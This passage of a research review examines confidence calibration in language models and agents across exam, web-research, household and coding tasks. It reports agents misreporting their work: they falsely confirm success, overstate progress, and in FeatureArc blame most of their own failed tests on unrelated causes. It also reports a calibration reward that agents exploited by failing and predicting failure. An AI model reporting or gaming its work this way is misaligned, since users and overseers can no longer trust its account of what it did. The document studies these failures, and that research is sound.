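A problem can become harder without any sign that something has gone wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem also had a version with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but left the correct answer unchanged. Every model answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one. The added passage reduced accuracy from 58.7% to 46.4%.

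In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 and were told not to solve it. Akimitsu then sorted each model-problem pair into one of four groups by the rating the model gave the version without the passage.

| Difficulty rating | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Pairs never solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 0.666 | 0.490 | 14% |
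| 4.2–6.5 | 0.677 | 0.534 | 13% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 0.594 | 0.491 | 20% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 0.381 | 0.320 | 42% |

Accuracy fell most on the problems that models had rated easiest, where noticing the added difficulty should have surprised them most. However, some of this pattern arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when someone adds a misleading passage. Such cases make up 42% of the group rated hardest but only 14% of the group rated easiest. Without them, the link between a low difficulty rating and a large loss weakens and is only marginally significant. It is no longer significant if we also leave out problems that a model solved less than a fifth of the time.

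"More confident" in the title of Akimitsu's paper refers to the models' difficulty ratings, which were 0.18 points lower on average for versions with the passage (p = 0.07). Akimitsu didn't ask the models how confident they were in their answers. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the problems the models had rated easiest and by 6.1 on those they had rated hardest, but the paper doesn't report how the difficulty ratings changed in either group.

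The ratings are also forecasts, because the models gave them without attempting the problems. They correspond to E in the formula, and nothing in the study corresponds to c. The models read the passage before giving their ratings, so it may have changed the expectation slightly. By contrast, the task description for the altered websites gave no hint of the change.

The models probably didn't notice that the passage had made the problems harder, since a model can follow a wrong idea to a wrong answer without meeting any obstacle it can detect. They used about as many tokens with the passage as without it, and they answered about 12% sooner. Their written explanations supported their answers in 84.6% of responses with the passage and 85.9% without it, so there was little visible confusion.

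The only sign of uncertainty, a faint one, was that models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often across the five attempts when the passage was present. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same answer. But each attempt was a separate conversation, so a model couldn't compare its answers.

Irrelevant material can lower a model's accuracy and may also lower its confidence. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added unrelated documents, old chat logs or misleading passages to problems from 11 test sets. With the misleading passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. With more distractors, the entropy of models' output rose, meaning they spread probability over more possible next words. Lee and colleagues interpret this as lower confidence. It might also reflect a messier prompt, and a model whose word probabilities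 are less certain may still state high confidence when asked.

Lee and colleagues' results also show a risk in applying the exam findings to agents. Giving models tools such as a search function and a calculator raised their scores on the clean problems, but with distractors present, models with tools did worse than those without. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to agents trusting whatever their tools return and carrying early mistakes into later steps. In the exam study, a model gave one answer with no tools and no feedback, so nothing during the task could have alerted it to a mistake.

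### Measuring what the agent noticed

Researchers could partly separate noticed from unnoticed difficulty using the records of the double-click experiment, because the prompt asked agents to give a short reason with each action. They could compare agents' claims in runs where the agent remarked that a click had done nothing with claims in the other runs. If the false claims come mainly from runs with no such remark, the agents probably missed the problem. The absence of a remark is weak evidence, though, because an agent may notice something without writing it down.

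Experimenters would do better to ask the agent to estimate its chance of success just before and just after the first click that fails, because that estimate can fall even when the agent would still declare the task done. But asking whether the click worked could draw the agent's attention to the problem. Experimenters could avoid this by copying the run at that point, asking the question in the copy and letting the original continue.

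For false confirmations, it helps to record whether the agent checked the saved data again. An agent that reports success after reloading the page and seeing that the change is missing has had a chance to notice the failure. Some agents apparently notice trouble. On tasks where Yin and colleagues blocked the path an agent was following, failed runs averaged 2.4 steps longer than successful ones, which suggests that the agents had tried to recover.

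The exam study didn't ask the models to rate, after answering, how hard each problem was and how likely their answer was to be right. If the passage cuts accuracy by 12 points and neither rating changes, the models didn't detect the added difficulty. If they rate the problem as harder but their confidence falls by much less than 12 points, they detected it but gave it too little weight. Either the forecast or a general tendency to trust finished answers could cause this. To tell these causes apart, researchers would still need to give the models different expectations for the same problems.

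## Research and household agents that revise their estimates as they work

Trouble that an agent never notices can't lower its rating, which limits what the website experiments can show. Trouble is easier to notice in web research, where an agent can see that a search has turned up nothing useful. Research agents also provide the best evidence that final ratings can track whether the agent succeeded.

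*Last Step Matters* tested five open-weight models on three sets of questions. BrowseComp's questions describe a person, work or place through several indirect clues, and BrowseComp-zh does the same in Chinese. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level exam questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, using a search engine and a page reader, and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100 at every step.

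| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 32% | 50% | 34% |
| Average steps per run | 31.6 | 20.7 | 13.5 |
| AUROC of the final rating, average of five models | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Across all three sets, the final ratings had an average AUROC of about 0.85. Halfway through a run, none of the tested signals averaged above 0.60, whether they came from the agent's ratings or its token probabilities. At 90% of the way through, every signal was still below 0.70.

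Suppose a user flags every run rated below 90% as a likely failure. At the end of the runs, this rule would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs would be failures. Halfway through, it would flag almost every run, and 64% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs.

The final ratings are still much too high, averaging 65% when about 31% of the runs succeeded. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that two older models ranked their answers well on BrowseComp but rated them too high. Answers rated below 70% were almost never right, but at most 53% of those rated 90–94% were right. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, started again after each low rating, its accuracy rose from 34% to as much as 55%, with an average of about four attempts per question.

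A high AUROC doesn't rule out a pull toward expectation. Suppose an agent forecasts 80% for every question and has w = 0.5. It would rate runs with a 10% chance of success at 45%, which is far too high, and runs with a 90% chance at 85%. The runs would still be in the right order. The good ranking in these studies shows that the ratings respond to something that distinguishes successes from failures, but not that they respond as much as they should.

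### Abandoned searches as failed expectations

*Last Step Matters* attributes the weak early ratings to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. One BrowseComp question asked for the name of a headmaster from the 1940s–60s who had a future Nobel Prize winner as a pupil and served as an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, rating that step at 70%, and then reworded the search (65%). Next it searched for headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize (60%), and then combined the prize with the ambassadorship (55%). That search led to Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and the agent's ratings rose to 85%, 90% and 95% as it checked the details.

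An abandoned path is a failed expectation because the agent expected that line of search to help. In this run, these failures had no lasting effect on the rating, which recovered as soon as the agent had a good candidate.

The researchers searched the trajectories for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. The true figures are probably higher, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches that people found in a sample of 200 runs.

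Before the last switch in a run, the correlation between rating and outcome was below 0.15 for every model and set of questions. Five steps after that switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might cause both more switching and less informative ratings, so the researchers also grouped one model's BrowseComp runs by how many of its eight attempts at each question had succeeded.

| Successes in eight attempts | Switches per run | AUROC just before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
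|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 10.6 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3–5 | 7.1 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 6–8 | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Runs on the hardest questions had more than three times as many switches as runs on the easiest, but the ratings after the last switch ranked outcomes almost as well on the hardest questions as on the easiest. So repeated disappointments don't seem to leave an agent unable to judge its final answer.

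In correct runs, the final rating was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run, while in incorrect runs it was 6 points lower. The rise is evidence against a strong and lasting overreaction to failed searches, which would have kept ratings low in correct runs. The fall was small enough that many failed runs still ended with high ratings, which either general optimism or a pull toward earlier, higher estimates could explain.

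However, nobody can identify the last switch until the run is over. After that switch, the agent is by definition on the path that produces its answer, and usually near the end of the run. Its ratings may become informative simply because it now has an answer to judge, in which case they would be weak evidence of how it handles disappointment.

The question also changed during the run. Under the main prompt, the agent rated how likely each step was to "yield high-value, relevant information", which a search can do even in a run that fails. The 31% success rate therefore doesn't show that the average rating of 77% halfway through was overconfident. In *BrowseConf*, whose setup the study follows, the agent rates how sure it is that its final answer is correct. Some of the jump in AUROC could therefore come from asking about correctness instead of the value of a step.

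The researchers partly addressed this by testing two other prompts on one model, both of which asked for the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer. The ratings again became informative only near the end. But both prompts asked about continuing on the current path. An agent might reasonably give its current search a 20% chance of leading to the answer and still see a 60% chance of finding the answer some other way. If it then succeeded some other way, its low rating would not have been a mistake.

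Path switching is also an incomplete explanation of the weak early ratings. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, one of the models had a mid-run AUROC of 0.66–0.72, compared with 0.56–0.62 on the research questions. The researchers suggest that coding agents change direction less because their actions leave lasting effects, and indeed they found only 2.1 switches per run there, compared with 8.5 on BrowseComp. But HLE runs averaged just 1.3 switches, and their mid-run ratings were weak too. (Those ratings come only from runs of at least 11 steps, which may include more switches than the average HLE run.)

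Some evidence of failure was available before the agents' ratings reflected it. In a small test on BrowseComp, a second model read the unfinished runs and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own ratings. At the end, the agent's ratings were better, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. The agent may have given too little weight to its failed searches while it was still working, although the second model also had the advantage of being asked about the whole run.

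### Household agents that revise too little

Yang and colleagues tested agents in simulated homes. The agents forecast the final result directly, before starting and again at each step. Eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each attempted 100 tasks, such as cleaning a stain and then sitting down. In about half the runs, something went wrong that the agent had no reason to expect, such as a held object falling to the floor.

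Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would meet nearly all of a task's requirements. They lowered these predictions as they worked, and every model's estimate was more accurate after the run than before it. But the final estimates were still generally too high.

Suppose an agent forecasts that it will meet all four requirements of a task, but it meets two. If it then reports that it met three, its update is incomplete because it has moved only half the distance from its forecast to the truth. Applied to the share of requirements met, the formula gives w = 0.5.

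A careful estimator also stays somewhat close to its forecast when its evidence is vague, as it was for the students taking trivia quizzes. The household agents had less reason to stay close to their forecasts. Each round they received an image and a written list of visible objects and the agent's own condition, and most unexpected changes showed up there immediately, so the forecasts deserved little weight by the end.

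The agents kept the same forecast from one report to the next 87.5% of the time. At that rate, an agent that makes nine reports changes its forecast about once per run. Keeping a forecast is often reasonable, because many steps produce no relevant information. When the agents did revise, their forecasts became 36 to 59 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model.

A more direct cause of the high final estimates was that the agents overstated their current progress, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points late in the run. At the end of a task, current progress and the final result are the same, so overstating progress is enough to make the final estimate too high, whether or not the forecast also influences it.

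Some agents misread the results of their own actions. One agent told to eat bread picked up an eggplant and ate it, reporting progress at both steps with over 95% confidence. Another dropped its bread because of a planned disturbance, saw that its hand was empty and concluded that it had finished eating, even though the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's recorded hunger hadn't changed. A third picked up a mop, lost it at the next step and reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

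These errors carried over into the forecasts. When an agent wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same step, its estimate of the final result rose by an average of 31 points and its accuracy fell by 27. All eight models generally became less confident after an explicit error message, such as a notice that they couldn't reach a destination, but they often missed problems they had to find in the scene.

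The forecast could still be part of the problem. An agent that expects to succeed may be quicker to take an empty hand as evidence that the meal is finished, and its earlier optimistic reports remain in the history it reads. Removing those reports from some runs would show whether they affect its judgment.

The confidence figures in this study measure how sure the agent is that its list of completed requirements is exactly right, so an agent that correctly reports complete failure should be highly confident. The calibration error of this confidence was lower after the task than before it in all eight models. It fell from 0.34 to 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only from 0.144 to 0.137 for GPT-6.1 Terra.

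### Foresight, easy tasks and short runs

A final rating can rank runs well without reflecting how the agent handled any of them. Hathidara ran the best check on this, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now dated model, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. At each step, the agent stated the chance that the whole episode would succeed. It succeeded in 20% of episodes.

The simplest measure, pooled AUROC, compares every step of every successful run with every step of every failed run. As in the coding studies, an agent can score well on it just by telling easy tasks from hard ones.

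A less obvious problem is that differences in run length can raise the AUROC on their own. Suppose a successful run takes 10 steps, a failed run continues to the limit of 30, and each step gets a rating that depends only on its step number and falls as that number rises. Comparing every step of one run with every step of the other gives 10 × 30 = 300 pairs. The last 20 steps of the failed run rank below every step of the successful one, so 200 pairs are correct. The other 100 pairs compare the first 10 steps of each run, and half of them count as correct on average. The AUROC is therefore 250/300, or 0.83.

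In the real runs, successful episodes made up 20% of episodes but only 5.7% of steps, so they must have been about a quarter as long as the failed ones on average.

| Steps compared | Agent's confidence | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Success and failure at the same task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Same task and same step number | 0.633 | 0.5 |

Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty but not of length, so ranking them by number of steps still scores 0.750, compared with the agent's 0.651. The agent would have ranked its attempts better if it had become less confident with every step. The steady fall in confidence among raters in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study would therefore have helped in this setting.

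When the step number is matched as well, the AUROC measures only the agent's insight into how an attempt is going. It is 0.633 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.72), which is better than chance but much lower than the 0.85 for research agents.

That 0.85 counts each run once, by its final rating, but it pools questions of very different difficulty. In the BrowseComp runs that the researchers divided by difficulty, the model succeeded in 91% of attempts at the easiest questions and 5% of those at the hardest. Recognising which questions were hard could therefore account for much of the score. The AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.82 within difficulty groups suggest that the ratings also contain information about the particular run. The eight attempts at each question would allow the stricter comparison that Hathidara makes.

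### What training on outcomes changes

Hathidara then trained the agent with the reward described earlier, which is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the actual chance of success. The agent attempted each training task six times, and the reward for the confidence it stated at each step depended on whether that attempt succeeded. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward.

| | Before training | After training |
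|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.48 | 0.08–0.16 |
| ECE | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC before any feedback | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC over the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| The same, between attempts at one task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Success rate | 20% | 19–20% |

Much of the large improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful episodes, so an agent that estimated a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have an expected calibration error near zero, even though its estimates would not distinguish successful episodes from failed ones.

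Ranking improved after training because the agent got better at recognising hard tasks. In a separate test at its most predictable setting, the untrained agent gave a rating of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks, so it had no expectation specific to the task. After training, its first ratings partly distinguished tasks it would solve from tasks it wouldn't. Its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task didn't detectably change.

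The training improved the formula's forecast, E, and removed much of the general optimism, b, but there is no sign that it improved the agent's response to events. An agent with better forecasts will have fewer surprises but may still misjudge those it has.

The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step, including the first, and the agent learns that the task is hard. It can learn what distinguishes a good attempt only from tasks with both successes and failures. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, training did improve the comparison between attempts at the same task, by 0.07 over the first three steps. The improvement disappeared over the full run, and a control experiment couldn't establish that the confidence reward had caused the early gain.

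Rewarding calibration can also lower accuracy. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained small search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence. An agent that states 0% confidence gets 0 whether its answer is correct (1 − 1) or wrong (0 − 0), so it can do reasonably well by failing and predicting it. On one set of factual questions, the smallest model's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94 while its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. A different reward, which always gave a correct answer more than a wrong one, kept accuracy at 46% but raised the AUROC only to 0.70.

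### Does it help to be able to check the answer?

Research agents' final ratings were much more informative than the reviews of finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study, which had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. One possible reason is that a research agent can check its answer against the question. *FALCA* (2026) describes BrowseComp's answers as hard to find but usually easy to verify. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) rejected 115 questions so that each remaining question would have only one answer that fit all its clues. An agent that has confirmed every clue can be nearly certain, whereas a coding agent doesn't see the hidden tests that decide whether its patch works.

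If this were the main reason, ratings should be less informative on exam questions, which usually have no list of clues to check. They were only somewhat less informative, with an average AUROC of 0.79 on HLE and 0.89 on BrowseComp, and the two were almost equal for Kimi K2.6, the largest model in the study. Coding agents should also judge their own success badly whenever they can't see the tests. Yet in *Last Step Matters*, the final ratings of three models had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 on TerminalBench, where agents also can't see the tests. The comparison with patches isn't exact, because many TerminalBench tasks have results an agent can inspect, such as a file or a running program, and the tasks may differ more in difficulty.

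Failure may also be easier for research agents to recognize than for coding agents. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 63 failures by a web-search agent on BrowseComp+, a related set of questions. In 33 of them, the agent said it couldn't find anyone or anything that fitted. In the other 30, it chose a candidate that matched only some of the clues. If an agent rated all such non-answers below its correct answers but couldn't tell wrong candidates from right ones, its AUROC would be 33/63 + ½ × 30/63, or 0.76. Much of the research agents' apparent ability to judge their own success could therefore come from knowing when they have found nothing. Coding agents seldom end up with nothing in this way, because even a bad patch looks like an answer.

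The 30 wrong candidates also show that agents don't always use the clues they have. *SearchAtlas* (2026) notes that search agents may settle on an answer without checking every clue.

Searching alone doesn't make a model's confidence informative. Xuan and colleagues measured a 3-billion-parameter model's average confidence in its wrong answers, with and without tools. On factual questions, training the model to search the web raised this confidence from 88% to 95% on one set and from 86% to 97% on another. On mathematics problems, training it to run code lowered the figure from 97% to 89%. They suggest the results differ because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search returns pages whether or not they answer the question. This is the reverse of the contrast between research and coding agents, but the model was small and simple factual questions offer fewer clues to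 check.

Coding agents' failures aren't mainly due to secret requirements either. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built software features in several stages without being told whether earlier stages had worked. Their work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the agent's own last test had passed, and 45.2% of the time when it had failed.

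Wang and colleagues then examined 60 cases in which an agent had tested every stated criterion and its tests had passed, but its work failed the hidden tests. In 34 cases, the first expectation the work failed to meet was explicit in the specification. In 12 it followed from the specification, and in 14 it followed from the existing code. The agents had the information they needed to check their work, but they misunderstood it or overlooked a case the work had to handle, and their tests often repeated the mistake.

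Better tests help only moderately. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) analysed 893 runs by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in which the agent's own test had passed. The patch worked in 72% of runs where the agent had run the test file or module the hidden tests belonged to, and in 60% of runs where it had run other project tests or only its own script.

The most direct support for the checking explanation comes from *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which tested agents on computer-aided design. Agents that produced a part in one attempt claimed success 98% of the time with an average confidence of 97%, so their ratings were almost no help in telling good parts from bad ones. When agents had to verify their work, their confidence became informative. The agent seems to need a check that would give a different result if the work were wrong, and such checks are easier to find for a list of clues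 than for a patch.

An agent must also accept the result. A failed test at the end of a job is as clear a bad surprise as a coding agent is likely to get. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with the agent's own test failing, and in 87.5% of them the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or on a pre-existing problem. It could have checked this by running the same test on the original code, but it did so in only 7% of those cases.

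## What models read as signs of difficulty

Difficulty can change a model's self-assessment only through something the model can read. Before the work, this is mainly the task description, and afterwards it also includes the model's own reasoning, with signs of difficulty such as "wait" and abandoned attempts. Cues in the task description can shape the forecast (E in the formula), and cues in the reasoning can shape the final rating (c). Most experiments on these cues use single questions because a page of reasoning is much easier to edit than a long agent run.

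### Cues in the question

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested 17 models with a game that didn't require them to state their confidence. To maximize the team's score, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen. Ackerman had used a separate test to identify the questions each model would get wrong, and a model that knows its own limits should pass those to its teammate.

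A model could also choose by visible features of the question, such as its topic, its length or the type of answer required. After controlling for these, Ackerman found that the correlation between a model's decisions and its correctness on the earlier test did not exceed 0.3 on any of four question sets. One reason is that models' internal uncertainty is a poor guide to correctness. Ackerman also measured this uncertainty directly, by how widely a model spread its probability over the answer options, and its correlation with the model's decisions reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. So models base their decisions partly on an internal signal.

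Visible features often predicted the decisions at least as well. Ackerman included among these features the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Some features misled the models, since nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted passing a question on were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models were more likely to pass on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

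Models may hold better information about difficulty than they use. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models' activations after the models had read a problem but before they wrote anything. The problems came from American school mathematics competitions, and each had a difficulty score based on students' results. One set of probes predicted this score, and another predicted how often the model would succeed. The researchers compared the probes with simpler predictors that used only the problem's words or its length.

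| Rank correlation with the true value | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own success, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's own success, from words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's own success, from length | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

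The activations predicted the model's success better than the words or the length did, so they contain more than surface cues. But they represent how hard problems are for people much more clearly than how hard they are for the model. This gap widened as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer and solved more problems.

Part of that widening may come from how success was measured. GPT-OSS attempted each problem only five times, so its success rate could take six values, and the better it did, the more problems tied at five out of five. The word-based predictions also got worse, which suggests success became harder to predict by any method. But the Qwen model attempted each problem 50 times, and its activations still predicted human difficulty much better than the model's own success.

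A probe can find information that a model never uses in its ratings. But if a model does base its forecast on how hard people would find a task, the forecast will be wrong wherever the model's abilities differ from people's. Such a model would often be surprised by a task's difficulty, even when it had understood the description.

### Phrases that go with confidence

Once a model has reasoned about a question, it can also read what it wrote. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) looks for phrases in that text that raise or lower confidence. Seven open models answered 21,500 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. The researchers added "So, the answer is" to the end of each piece of reasoning and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, not as verbalized confidence.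 As a check, they had models rate their own confidence from 1 to 10 and found broadly similar phrases.

They then used a regression to predict confidence from how often each phrase of one to five words appeared. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "really stuck" had the largest negative weight of any phrase listed, and "perhaps" and "stuck" were also negative. But "options hmm" and "option wait" predicted higher confidence, although a person would probably take both as signs of doubt. Some of the weights clearly reflect the question's subject. "Km upstream" lowered predicted confidence, presumably because it appears in word problems about boats, which the model found hard.

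To test whether the phrases cause changes in confidence, the researchers had the models answer the questions again, once with instructions to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence and once with instructions to use them. The table gives each model's accuracy and the highest average confidence consistent with the results. This maximum is the accuracy plus the expected calibration error. Average confidence reaches it if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, which was roughly the pattern here.

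| | Accuracy: normal | Avoiding phrases | Using phrases | Highest average confidence: normal | Avoiding phrases | Using phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Nemotron | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
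| Qwen2.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

Phi-4 mini gives the clearest result. When it avoided the phrases, its confidence apparently fell by about 16 points while its accuracy hardly changed. The results for the other models are less convincing. R1 Qwen3 became better calibrated because its accuracy rose rather than because its confidence fell. Qwen2.5, a large model, normally scored close to guessing, so its improvement may come more from the format of its answers than from a change in confidence.

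With the phrases, calibration error fell in five of the seven models, and Phi-4 mini's accuracy dropped to the level of guessing while its confidence fell sharply. These results don't support Ozaki and colleagues' claim that, as they had expected, using the phrases made models more overconfident.

### Is the effect causal?

Ordinary records can't show that a phrase like "really stuck" lowers confidence, because hard questions produce both the phrase and the low confidence. In this experiment, each model answers the same questions under different instructions, so any difference between conditions must come from something about the instructions rather than the difficulty of the questions.

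However, the instruction to avoid these phrases also included a remark that the model tended to be overconfident. Without that remark, Phi-4 mini's calibration error fell by 0.09 instead of 0.16, and Nemotron's by 0.01 instead of 0.08. In another test, the researchers gave no instruction and instead made the phrases less likely by lowering their scores as the model wrote. This also reduced calibration error in several models and mostly preserved accuracy, which is better evidence that the wording itself matters.

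Avoiding randomly chosen phrases made calibration worse in all seven models, so the choice of phrases seems to matter too. But it also reduced accuracy by 2 to 47 points, so it evidently disrupted the reasoning. A control that did not change accuracy would be more informative. The method largely failed on two Llama models. For Llama 3.3, avoiding the targeted phrases increased calibration error and cut accuracy from 38% to 28%.

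The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the results. In most models, longer reasoning had almost no effect on confidence, and the direction of the effect varied. Avoiding the phrases made reasoning considerably shorter, but average confidence was nearly the same for short and long answers. It was also nearly the same in all three conditions at any given length, which suggests that any average effect of the phrases was small.

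In the experiment, the models avoided or used only phrases associated with high confidence, so it doesn't test whether adding "really stuck" would lower a model's confidence. For expressions of struggle, the regression shows only a correlation.

### Removing the struggle from the text

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test, which edits signs of difficulty out of finished reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 1,000 trivia questions and stated its confidence in words and numbers. GPT-4.1 then edited the reasoning. In one version, it removed hedging words such as "maybe" and "I think". In another, it removed backtracking and the alternatives the model had considered, leaving a straight path to the final answer. The original model then gave a new answer and confidence rating based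 on the edited text.

| Reasoning the model saw | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Highest average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Without hedging words | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Without backtracking or alternatives | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Both edits made the model more confident without changing its accuracy. Since the question and the model stayed the same, this is good causal evidence that visible struggle lowers a model's stated confidence. Here the lower ratings were also more accurate. Without the backtracking and alternatives, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning, and it got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The pattern was the same on a second set of factual questions.

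Removing the hedging words instead made the ratings too high but better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Yoon and colleagues attribute the better ranking to the model using almost only two ratings, 95% and 65%. But merging ratings that had ranked answers correctly would lower the AUROC, so some of the original variation must have been unrelated to correctness. Hedging seems mainly to have lowered ratings in general, offsetting some of the optimism (b in the formula), while backtracking and alternatives carried information about the particular answer.

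In one run, for example, the model gave the correct answer, the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes, every time the researchers checked. Its confidence rose when it recalled that he had also created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles instead, and rose again as it rejected Pericles. An edited version of the run that left out Pericles would hide that the model had considered another answer and why it rejected him.

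Reasoning length is a weaker clue to difficulty. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking Out Loud* that on science questions, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Small models' calibration error rose modestly once the reasoning passed 10,000 tokens, so their confidence apparently didn't fall far enough to match their accuracy on the longest attempts. R1's confidence fell more steeply, and its calibration error stayed lower.

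This seems to conflict with the finding by Ozaki and colleagues that length hardly affects confidence. Different measures of confidence may explain some of the difference. After a long chain of reasoning, a model often puts nearly all its probability on one option, which leaves that probability little room to vary, but its stated confidence can still be only 70%. Ackerman also saw very concentrated probabilities when models reasoned before answering. The studies also used different models. R1, which had the strongest trend, is far larger than any model in the phrase experiment.

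Models probably reason longer because a question is hard, and the extra length probably doesn't make their doubts more accurate. When Yoon and colleagues made models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A model that treated length as a sign of difficulty would underestimate its chance of success on those problems.

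### Confidence and backtracking inside the model

So far, backtracking has appeared as evidence a model uses when it rates itself, but low confidence may also cause the backtracking. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open models with 32 billion parameters each, in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Each time a model proposed an answer during its reasoning, they asked for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9.

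The researchers averaged the model's internal activations at 100 high-confidence points and at 100 low-confidence points, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they added to or subtracted from the activations while the model was running. Subtracting it lowered stated confidence by 3.3 to 5.2 points on the ten-point scale and raised the probability that the next word would be a word like "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points. Adding it had the opposite effects, though stated confidence rose by only about one point because it was usually already near the top of the scale.

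The researchers built a second direction from the difference between points where the model stopped with its answer and points where it carried on. This direction controlled backtracking about as well as the first, but it changed stated confidence by at most about 0.6 points. So whatever these models represent as confidence appears to influence whether they backtrack, but a tendency to backtrack alone has little immediate effect on their confidence.

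They also reworded a single sentence. When the model was about to finish, they replaced its final proposal with a hedged version of the same answer. In Qwen 3, this raised the probability of a backtracking word by 32 percentage points, compared with 10 for a neutral replacement. Confident wording did much less to stop a model that was about to backtrack. This is cleaner evidence on wording than the phrase experiment, because the preceding reasoning and the answer stay the same. But it measures whether the model keeps working, not how it rates itself.

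Together with the editing experiment, these results suggest a possible loop. A model with low confidence backtracks more, the backtracking adds visible doubt to its reasoning, and the doubt lowers its later rating. Its initial confidence could then affect the final rating even if the model never refers back to a forecast. In line with this, when the intervention continued after the model proposed an answer, increasing confidence shortened the remaining reasoning by an average of 1,323 tokens, and decreasing confidence lengthened it by 2,511. However, nobody has tested the whole loop, and Cheng and colleagues caution that a direction that can control backtracking isn't necessarily what the model relies on without intervention.

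Much of the backtracking in these models did not change the answer. In 84–89% of runs, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed it five to nine times on average. A single "wait" is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong, though a large number of them may be stronger evidence. Olmo 3, one of the three models, made about 9 proposals in runs with a single answer and about 27 in runs with three or more different answers.

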